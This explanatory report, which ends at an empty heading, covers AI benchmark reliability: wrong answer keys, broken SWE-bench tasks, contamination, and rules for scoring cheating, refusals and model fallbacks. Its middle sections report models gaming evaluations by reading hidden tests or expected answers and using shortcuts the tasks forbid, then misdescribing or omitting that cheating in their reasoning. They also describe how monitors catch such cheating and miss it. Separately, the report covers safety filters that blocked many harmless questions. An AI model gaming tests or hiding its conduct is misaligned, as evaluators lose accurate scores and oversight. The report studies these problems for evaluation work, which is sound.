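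The 84% is the share of flags that were right, and doesn't measure how many faults the method missed. The method can't detect faults in items that every model fails or every model solves, because identical marks don't correlate with anything. A sound item can also have a low average correlation with the others if it requires a different skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is unrealistic for a new benchmark or one as expensive to run as ARC-AGI-3.

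### Strong models that agree against the key

If every strong model gives the same answer and the key has a different one, the key is worth rechecking. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in December 2026 with twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes, all twelve models gave the same answer and disagreed with the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review had already covered 34 of the 63, so 29 were new.

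The method rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed most of the known errors. That earlier review had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the method missed the other 51 (60%). A single model can break the unanimity if it makes the same mistake as the key or has memorised the key.

An evaluator can accept a smaller majority, but the flags then become less reliable. In the medical audit, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same non-key answer to 94 of the questions that no model answered correctly. *From Small to Large* reports that the auditor faulted 59 of these 94, or 63%, even after a second reviewer had tried to defend the published key. The comparison with MMLU is rough, because several of the medical models were small and medical questions more often have two defensible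 answers. Among all the questions that no model answered correctly, 65 were still faulted after the second review, but only 18 of those had a plainly wrong key. Most of the others were ambiguous or had an equally good alternative answer.

When all models fail a question but don't agree on one answer, their failure is much weaker evidence that the question or its key is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that most of the keys were correct. But of the seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, six had a wrong key or more than one correct option. In statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly, and confirmed only two wrong keys. The other questions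 with very low scores were difficult, needed an image or referred to another question.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding tasks have no single correct answer for models to agree on, so auditors have to examine the tasks that models keep failing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, but not the tests, and its change must pass every test. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether limits of the models or faults in the tasks explained the slowdown.

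OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. This means at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed by their judgment, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were the hardest part of the benchmark.

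In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name for the function failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The remaining seven had other problems.

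If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question, which pointed to contamination.

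To look for more evidence of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. GPT-5 could see the solution, so a separate judge checked that it had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's number, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short hint. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but we can't tell from them how many points contamination added to each model's score.

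Verbatim recall is stronger evidence of memorisation than a plausible reconstruction. In the medical study, the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone, but two raters who inspected 120 successful reconstructions agreed that 107 could be inferred from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. *From Small to Large* also asked models to complete questions from their first halves. Telling the models which benchmark a question came from barely helped, and near-verbatim completions were rare.

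OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same probe had found less contamination. Epoch still has a page for the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

### The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months; The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates its retraction to 8 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

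OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

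The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may also have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original fix. Removing the broken tasks would therefore not necessarily raise every score.

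### Do these methods favour the models' answers?

Evaluators who use models to find errors risk replacing correct keys with mistakes that the models share. The MMLU study suggests that this risk is small when people make the final decision. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases with a wrong key. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. Automatically adopting the models' answer would have replaced these two wrong keys with two other wrong ones. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers called tasks broken more readily than the AI agents did, which would be surprising if the agents were inventing faults.

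Models can invent faults when the standard of correctness is looser. In November 2026 a project using Claude Opus 5.5 listed 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that experts quickly recognised many of them as the model's own errors. The first supposed error on the list was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. A computational astrophysicist found the wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence. A multiple-choice key is easier to check than such a claim, but an evaluator should still check any fault a model flags before accepting it.

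An auditor who checks only the items that models failed can restore points they deserved, but will never find wrong answers that were marked correct. For example, OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, and the main problems it found were tests that demanded too much. The July audit first filtered tasks by their instructions and tests as well as by model failures, and it found many tests that demanded too little.

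Auditing only the items that one model failed can also distort a ranking. If models A and B each score 70 out of 100, and each failed ten items with overly strict tests that the other passed, an audit of A's failures would raise A to 80 and leave B at 70, although they are equally good. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks based on its own model's failures. This bias did not enter any published ranking because OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, but it would have if OpenAI had repaired the 82 tasks instead.

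Corrections sometimes change the ranking very little. In the medical study, removing all 125 questions with confirmed flags raised every model's accuracy by two or three points, and only two models, which had been tied, changed places. Part of the rise was automatic because every model had failed the same 65 of those questions. Removing those 65 alone would raise a score of 86.8% to 88.7%. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the audit was right. The 60 questions that every model had solved are a better check, and the auditor faulted none of them. But the auditor was also a language model, so it might have accepted a wrong key for the same reason as the other twelve models. A human review of those 60 questions would be more informative.

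### What blind human review can and cannot fix

Reviewers who see the official answer first tend to look for reasons why it is right, and those who know that twelve models disagree with it may look for reasons why it is wrong. To reduce both biases, reviewers can solve the item before they see either answer. Mixing suspicious items with ordinary ones also helps, because reviewers then don't expect a fault every time. *From Small to Large* used such a mixture and hid the models' answers, although its auditor could see the official answer from the start. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own judgment before reading the AI analysis, but they received only tasks that the filter had already flagged. The other 445 tasks got no human review.

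Blinding does not make reviewers more competent or give them more time. Two experts who share a misconception will both approve a wrong key that matches it. Even careful experts may disagree on an ambiguous question, and the evaluator then has to rewrite it, accept both answers or remove it. Finding some faults takes particular knowledge. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai-language exam questions, text-recognition software had turned a Thai seven into a similar-looking three, and Truong and colleagues needed a native speaker to review the set. A reviewer who reads only the question cannot tell that its answer has leaked, because the question may be sound.

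Graders should also be tested on answers whose correct mark is already known. The medical study used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade free-text answers. The model accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct choice word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. Because those cases are easy to grade, a clinician also reviewed 50 of the model's decisions and agreed with 49. For coding tasks, the equivalent is to check that the tests pass a correct solution written in a different way and fail a deliberately incomplete one.

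## How to score attempts that cheated, were refused or were answered by another model

Even with sound questions and an accurate grader, some attempts are not clearly successes or failures. A model may pass a coding task by finding the expected answer in the test software, or its developer's safety filter may block a question and send it to a different model. The evaluator needs a rule for scoring such attempts, and that rule can determine the score.

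Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It solves three properly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% (3/6) if the evaluator drops the four cheated tasks.

Evaluators usually want to know how many tasks a model would have solved if it had been unable to cheat. If a model solved three of ten tasks, failed three and cheated on four, it might have solved none of those four without cheating or all of them, so its score would have been between 30% and 70%. Dropping the four gives 50%, which assumes that the model would have solved half of them, as it did with the other six. That is too generous if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve. It also rewards cheating, since a model that would have failed all four gets 50% instead of 30%.

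### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, this choice made a far larger difference to a real result. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

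METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization looks for such runs. METR tests a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. An evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these checks.

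For Sol, METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, compared with 2.3 times in the ten-task example. Time horizons are more sensitive because METR derives them from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the curve falls to 50% only at lengths for which METR has hardly any tasks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three estimates are far above that limit, and the interval around the third extends well past it.

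METR did not endorse any of the three numbers. Its standard rule gives the most plausible one, but that rule assumes Sol could not have solved any of the tasks on which it cheated. Dropping the cheated runs left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for such a strong model. Counting these runs as successes mixes skill at software work with skill at finding loopholes.

The true figure could be lower than even 11.3 hours. If reviewers missed cheating on a long task, that run counted as a success and raised the estimate.

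METR judged from other evidence, benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research work. This evidence is weaker than METR's own measurement would have been, because some of it came from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's text before publication. The strict estimate of 11.3 hours is consistent with that judgment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

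The rule can also change a ranking. METR added GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, to its time-horizon page on 10 April 2026. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that its time horizon was 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was either far behind it or slightly ahead, depending on the rule. Smith's article is AI-generated and relies on an observer's summary of METR's results, so these figures are less certain than those for Sol. Both estimates for GPT-5.4 are below the 16-hour limit, so neither depends on extending the curve far beyond METR's tasks.

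### How often models try to cheat

Like Sol, other models try to cheat. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models on its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The study defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model searched the records of each run for such shortcuts and found attempts by all five models.

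The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

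Sol therefore stood out much less on AISI's tests than on METR's. A cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, and METR suspects the prompt and the exact wording of the instructions matter too. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but it thinks developers' training methods have a substantial effect.

An attempt to cheat may also fail, and Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, counted only runs in which a model succeeded by cheating. They searched past records at their employer, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. They found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular software vulnerability. These are also minimum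 figures. They are much lower than AISI's rates, but the two organisations tested different things, so the comparison does not show that cheating has increased.

A model might search the web for a solution against the rules, find nothing, and then solve the task properly. That run would count as attempted cheating in AISI's study, but not as a success due to cheating in Hamin and Edelman's. A rule that "cheating counts as failure" is too vague unless it specifies how to score such a run. An evaluator measuring ability should give credit if the forbidden search clearly contributed nothing, but one measuring whether a model follows rules should not.

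### Deciding whether an attempt was cheating

Evaluators also disagree on what cheating is. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. Some models passed CVE-Bench tasks by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of using the vulnerability in question. CAISI learned little from these passes about the skill it wanted to test, even if the instructions did not forbid that approach.

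This definition suits an evaluator who cares about what a score means, but it also gives them a lot of freedom to decide afterwards that an unexpected solution was illegitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends putting the rules in the prompt and including only those the evaluator intends to enforce. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt banned looking up any further information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the software's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt explicitly allows downloading the source code. It also warns that an attempt will count as a failure if it achieves the required outcome without using the specified vulnerability.

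Transformer reports that OpenAI attributes Sol's misbehaviour partly to the model reading instructions too permissively. If so, more explicit instructions might prevent some of its cheating on METR's tasks, and its score would then depend less on how METR treats cheating. METR's results don't include a comparison of different prompts, so they don't settle this.

Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for that action in 87%. AISI staff read the records of the runs before publishing a capability result. They know of no successful cheating in AISI's published results, but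 can't rule out cheating they failed to detect.

CAISI found that language-model reviewers did better when they could see the intended solution. However, these reviewers may flag a legitimate solution merely because it differs from the intended one. CAISI accepts some false alarms at first because people can check them later, whereas nobody will check a run that no reviewer flagged. It also combines the verdicts of several reviewers and uses their disagreements to find unclear rules.

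AISI once misconfigured a task so that it was impossible, and one model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. An evaluator should drop such a task for every model, because no honest attempt could pass it. If only the runs that cheated were dropped, the models that didn't cheat would still be marked as failing the task.

### Claude Fable 5's refusals and fallbacks

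On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which raised a similar scoring problem without any cheating. Separate filters called classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback that sent the prompt to Opus 4.8.

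The filters also blocked many harmless exam questions. Three evaluators dealt with this in different ways.

When filters stopped Fable 5 from answering and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's composite index with 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from another company. The result's label named Opus 4.8 as the fallback model, and Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks. Anthropic had said that it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be true, since science exam questions trigger the filters more often than most customers' work does.

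On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored at most 46%, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's run as the fallback. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the rest, it contributed roughly four of Fable 5's 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have led with about 49% without them. If Opus 4.8 got every one of them right, Fable 5 alone would have scored only 44% and lost its lead. The first assumption is more realistic, so the ranking probably did not depend on the fallback.

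Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals and names the benchmarks most affected, including GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this lowered Fable 5's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank there from 2nd to 94th.

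The lower GPQA Diamond score, 55.56%, mainly measures how often the filters let a question through, not how good Fable 5 is at science. The 37.6-point difference between the two scores consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after the filters blocked Fable 5. The two models together got 6.8% of the questions wrong. Fable 5 therefore answered between 55.6% and 62.4% of the questions itself, depending on which model made those mistakes. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.56/62.38, or 89%.

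Fable 5.1, released in September, still refused often. This time its fallbacks were Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Opus 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores for several benchmarks. For two of them, it also gives the number of tasks that used a fallback, so readers can calculate a third score for only the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed without help.

| Benchmark | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures | Tasks without a fallback only |
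|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, and the runs with a fallback passed 32 of 195. The 41.8% in the last column is not a good estimate of how Fable 5.1 would have done on all 262 tasks without the filters, because those 67 may be easier than the rest. In the 10.69% figure, a task counts as failed even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work and a fallback took over for one step.

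The third approach came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes more than 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, which over 250 industry experts helped to develop. Its evaluators separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken part. They had to search the logs to do so, because Anthropic's coding harness recorded the switch there and not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives these results:

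| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by Fable 5 alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| All, including fallbacks | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

GPT-5.5 came out ahead of Fable 5 on both scores. The gaps are small, but the agreement makes the ranking more convincing than either score would alone. The comparison in the first row is also fair in that it drops the same tasks for all three models.

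According to the article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. An average weighted by that refusal rate would give 21.0% overall, not 22.0%. The evaluators may have used different weights or counted refusals differently.

Dropping refused tasks from a score can hide failures that affect customers. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. But Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Giving Fable 5 zero for those would lower its average to 90.3. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on them as on the others, it would lead by nearly two points.

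Errors elsewhere in a test can make a mixed score even harder to interpret. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested how well models direct a team of other models, and ran Fable 5 with an automatic fallback. The fallback occurred 124 times, mostly in one security scenario. An unrelated software fault also froze that scenario, so the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on it directly, with a time limit, and used the result in Fable 5's score. Fable 5's recorded result for that scenario, only one of six rounds passed, therefore measures Opus 4.8's performance rather than its own.

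### Should a leaderboard rank models or services?

Customers always use a model as part of a service that also includes filters, fallbacks and limits. Whether a leaderboard should rank the model or the service became a practical question with Fable 5, because the two could differ so much.

The programming benchmark ProgramBench is the most extreme case. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and was not open to the public. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, and notes that Fable 5's filters blocked the tasks. Fable 5 would get Opus 4.8's score if every task went to that fallback model, or zero if every refusal counted as a failure, and neither score would measure the model Anthropic had trained.

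Researchers who track AI progress, and governments that worry about dangerous abilities, have a strong reason to want a score for the model alone, because they need to know what it can do if someone gets past the filters. A score that includes another model's answers can also mislead people about which model answered the questions. If fallback answers count, a developer could improve a weak model's score by sending its hardest questions to a stronger one.

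On the other side, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. Buyers care about what they will receive. *ClawArena-Team* notes that Anthropic recommended retrying refused prompts on another Claude model. A test with this fallback therefore reflects normal use better than one without it.

But the service can change while the product keeps its name. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and later released it again with an additional cybersecurity filter. Mercor, which tested the re-released version, reports in *Fable 5 is back* that it scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about ten points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new filter, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Results for other professional work hardly changed. A buyer who relied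 on the June score in the summer would have expected too much.

The relevant GPQA Diamond score also depends on how a customer accessed the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered blocked questions, so 93.18% applies to their users. A company that connected its own software without switching on the fallback got no answer to those questions, so 55.56% is closer to its experience. Neither score applies to a customer whose questions never trigger the filters, such as a lawyer checking contracts.

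A leaderboard can therefore rank services, but it should say which service each score describes. Publishing both scores and the fallback rate, as Vals AI did for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench in September, lets buyers choose the number that fits their use. A combined score is acceptable if fallbacks are rare and the label mentions them. When fallbacks occur in three quarters of the tasks, as on SRE Bench, listing the result under one model's name is no longer reasonable.

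### Choosing the rule before the test

The best default is to count cheating attempts as failures. This prevents a model from gaining by breaking the rules, and it gives a cautious estimate of honest ability if reviewers catch most cases. Counting them as successes is useful mainly as an upper limit, or for studying how well a model can find loopholes. Dropping them is reasonable if they are few or if the task was faulty.

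CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. If a model properly solves 150 of 300 tasks and cheats on three, it scores 50.0% if the cheated runs count as failures and 50.5% if they are discarded. If it cheats on 60, the scores are 50% and 62.5%. Two models in the same ranking could end up under different rules because one cheated slightly more often, so the evaluator should pick one rule for all of them, even if that means recalculating some scores.

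Closing the loophole and rerunning the task for every model is often better. For example, CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access so that models can't look up the solution. Reruns take time and money, but they let evaluators observe what the model does instead of guessing what it would have done.

The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing any scores. With GPT-5.4, the choice of rule determined whether OpenAI or Anthropic had the better model, so anyone who chose after seeing both estimates could have picked the winner. Even an honest evaluator can skew the result, because people look harder for mistakes in results that surprise them and may check an unexpectedly high score for cheating but not an expected one. Applying the same checks to every model avoids this.

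A written rule should cover refusals, partial fallbacks and failed attempts to cheat, as well as technical failures such as the ten Gemini problems that Epoch marked as wrong. Some cases will still fall outside the rule. Fable 5's fallback was new in June, and evaluators had to decide quickly how to treat it. In such cases, they can publish the results under each reasonable rule and choose one for later models.

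A fixed rule does not guarantee a usable score. METR already had a standard rule when it tested Sol, and it gave a result of 11.3 hours. How heavily that result depended on the treatment of cheating became clear only when METR also calculated the alternatives.

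## When to publish a score and when to hold it back

An evaluator who doubts a result has several options between publishing it in full and saying nothing. Evaluators used all of these in 2026.

| Choice | Case | What readers got |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with a warning | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Three time horizons, none of which METR endorsed |
| Give only a lower bound | METR on Claude Mythos Preview | A time horizon of at least 16 hours |
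| Give a judgment in words | METR on Claude Mythos 5 | "Roughly on-trend" |
| Leave out one condition and say why | ARC Prize on Claude Opus 5 | A score at high effort and none at maximum |
| Postpone until a check is finished | Epoch AI on its revision of FrontierMath | Corrections only after human review |
| Decline to test | ARC Prize on Claude Fable 5 | The reason for the refusal |

### METR's rule and its list of missing models

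METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it "can stand behind". This takes at least one to two weeks. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but the software that runs the tasks often breaks, or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart runs. They also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish, because a model that ran out would look weaker than it is. The review for cheating takes more time.

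METR's page on time horizons also lists recent models that have no estimate, which after the update of 8 May 2026 were Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The list is useful because readers might otherwise assume that a model missing from the chart was too weak to matter. But it doesn't explain why each model has no estimate. METR says only that it has limited capacity and gives priority to tests that help people assess the risks of autonomous AI. GPT-5.5 could be missing because nobody had time to test it, or because METR tested it and did not trust the result. The second explanation is at least plausible, since GPT-5.5 often tried to cheat in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. METR could make the reason clear by adding a word such as "untested" or "withheld" beside each name.

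### The lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had too few long tasks. Its task set, enlarged in January, had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Even fewer take over 16 hours, so METR has little data at the point where a strong model's success rate falls to 50%.

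Suppose five tasks are longer than 16 hours and a model passes four of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28% to 99%, so its time horizon could be shorter than those tasks or much longer. Even if the model passed all five, the interval would start at 48%, so the horizon could still be shorter than those tasks. METR runs each task repeatedly, but this helps less than one might expect because models often pass or fail the same task every time. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

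Adding long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. The January enlargement raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon caught up with the larger task set. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. METR (2026) also found that its results became more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the limit of the task set.

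"At least 16 hours" means that the estimate fell at or beyond the edge of the range METR trusts, not that we can be 95% sure the true figure is above 16 hours. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was less than half the estimate, and an interval for Mythos Preview would probably also include values below 16 hours.

A lower bound on a model's ability can only give people a reason to worry. A government that wants to know whether a model is still too weak to do weeks of research on its own needs an upper bound, and METR did not have the tasks to provide one.

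### Judgments in words

In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get an upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) reported that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks. Instead, it published a judgment that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The evidence included a small amount of information from Anthropic and the model's mistakes. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

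In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing Opus 5.5. A time horizon would not have answered either question directly. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, compared with more than a hundred for a time horizon. One task was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested Opus 5.5's judgment of conceptual arguments.

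METR recorded its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. METR (2026) described the model as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. By November, METR had also completed a larger study of Anthropic that drew on much more inside information. It therefore dated the older findings and directed readers to the newer study. This is a good way to publish a late result because readers can see which evidence the result leaves out.

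The larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a different compromise. It gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning. METR discloses this at the start and lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing.

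A judgment in words can answer the question a decision-maker has, but it is harder to check than a number, and readers cannot plot it on a chart beside earlier models' scores.

METR also worked on the shortage of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presented new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. One of the new tasks was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can evidently pass METR's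 bar without being useful, so a pass rate alone would have given too favourable an impression.

### ARC Prize's deadline and its rules on omissions

ARC Prize's policy is to publish a result within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model was already public when tested. Sponsors can't extend the deadline, and the policy makes no exception for a finished result that staff still doubt. But the policy sets no deadline for starting or finishing a test of a public model, so ARC Prize could avoid an awkward result by leaving the test incomplete. METR sets no publication deadline, which gives it time for difficult cases, but readers can't tell when a missing score is suspiciously late.

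When ARC Prize leaves out a level of reasoning effort, it promises to tell readers and explain why. The usual reason is technical, such as requests that keep timing out at high effort. In July 2026, ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short for other levels.

This omission did not affect the main conclusion, that Opus 5 had set a record, because a run at maximum effort could have raised the model's best score but not lowered it. The omission matters more to readers comparing models at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra later gained about eight points between high and maximum effort in the Standard harness, and Opus 5 might have gained more or less.

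ARC Prize can also invalidate a published score. If it has reason to believe that someone has targeted its test items or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates, and its board recommends a response after consulting the academic panel. ARC Prize may then remove the score, announce that it was invalid and ban those responsible from future tests, permanently if necessary. The announcement is important for anyone who has already cited the score, because ARC Prize sometimes unlists old models too, and they could not tell from the removal alone whether the score was invalid.

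### The refusal to test Claude Fable 5

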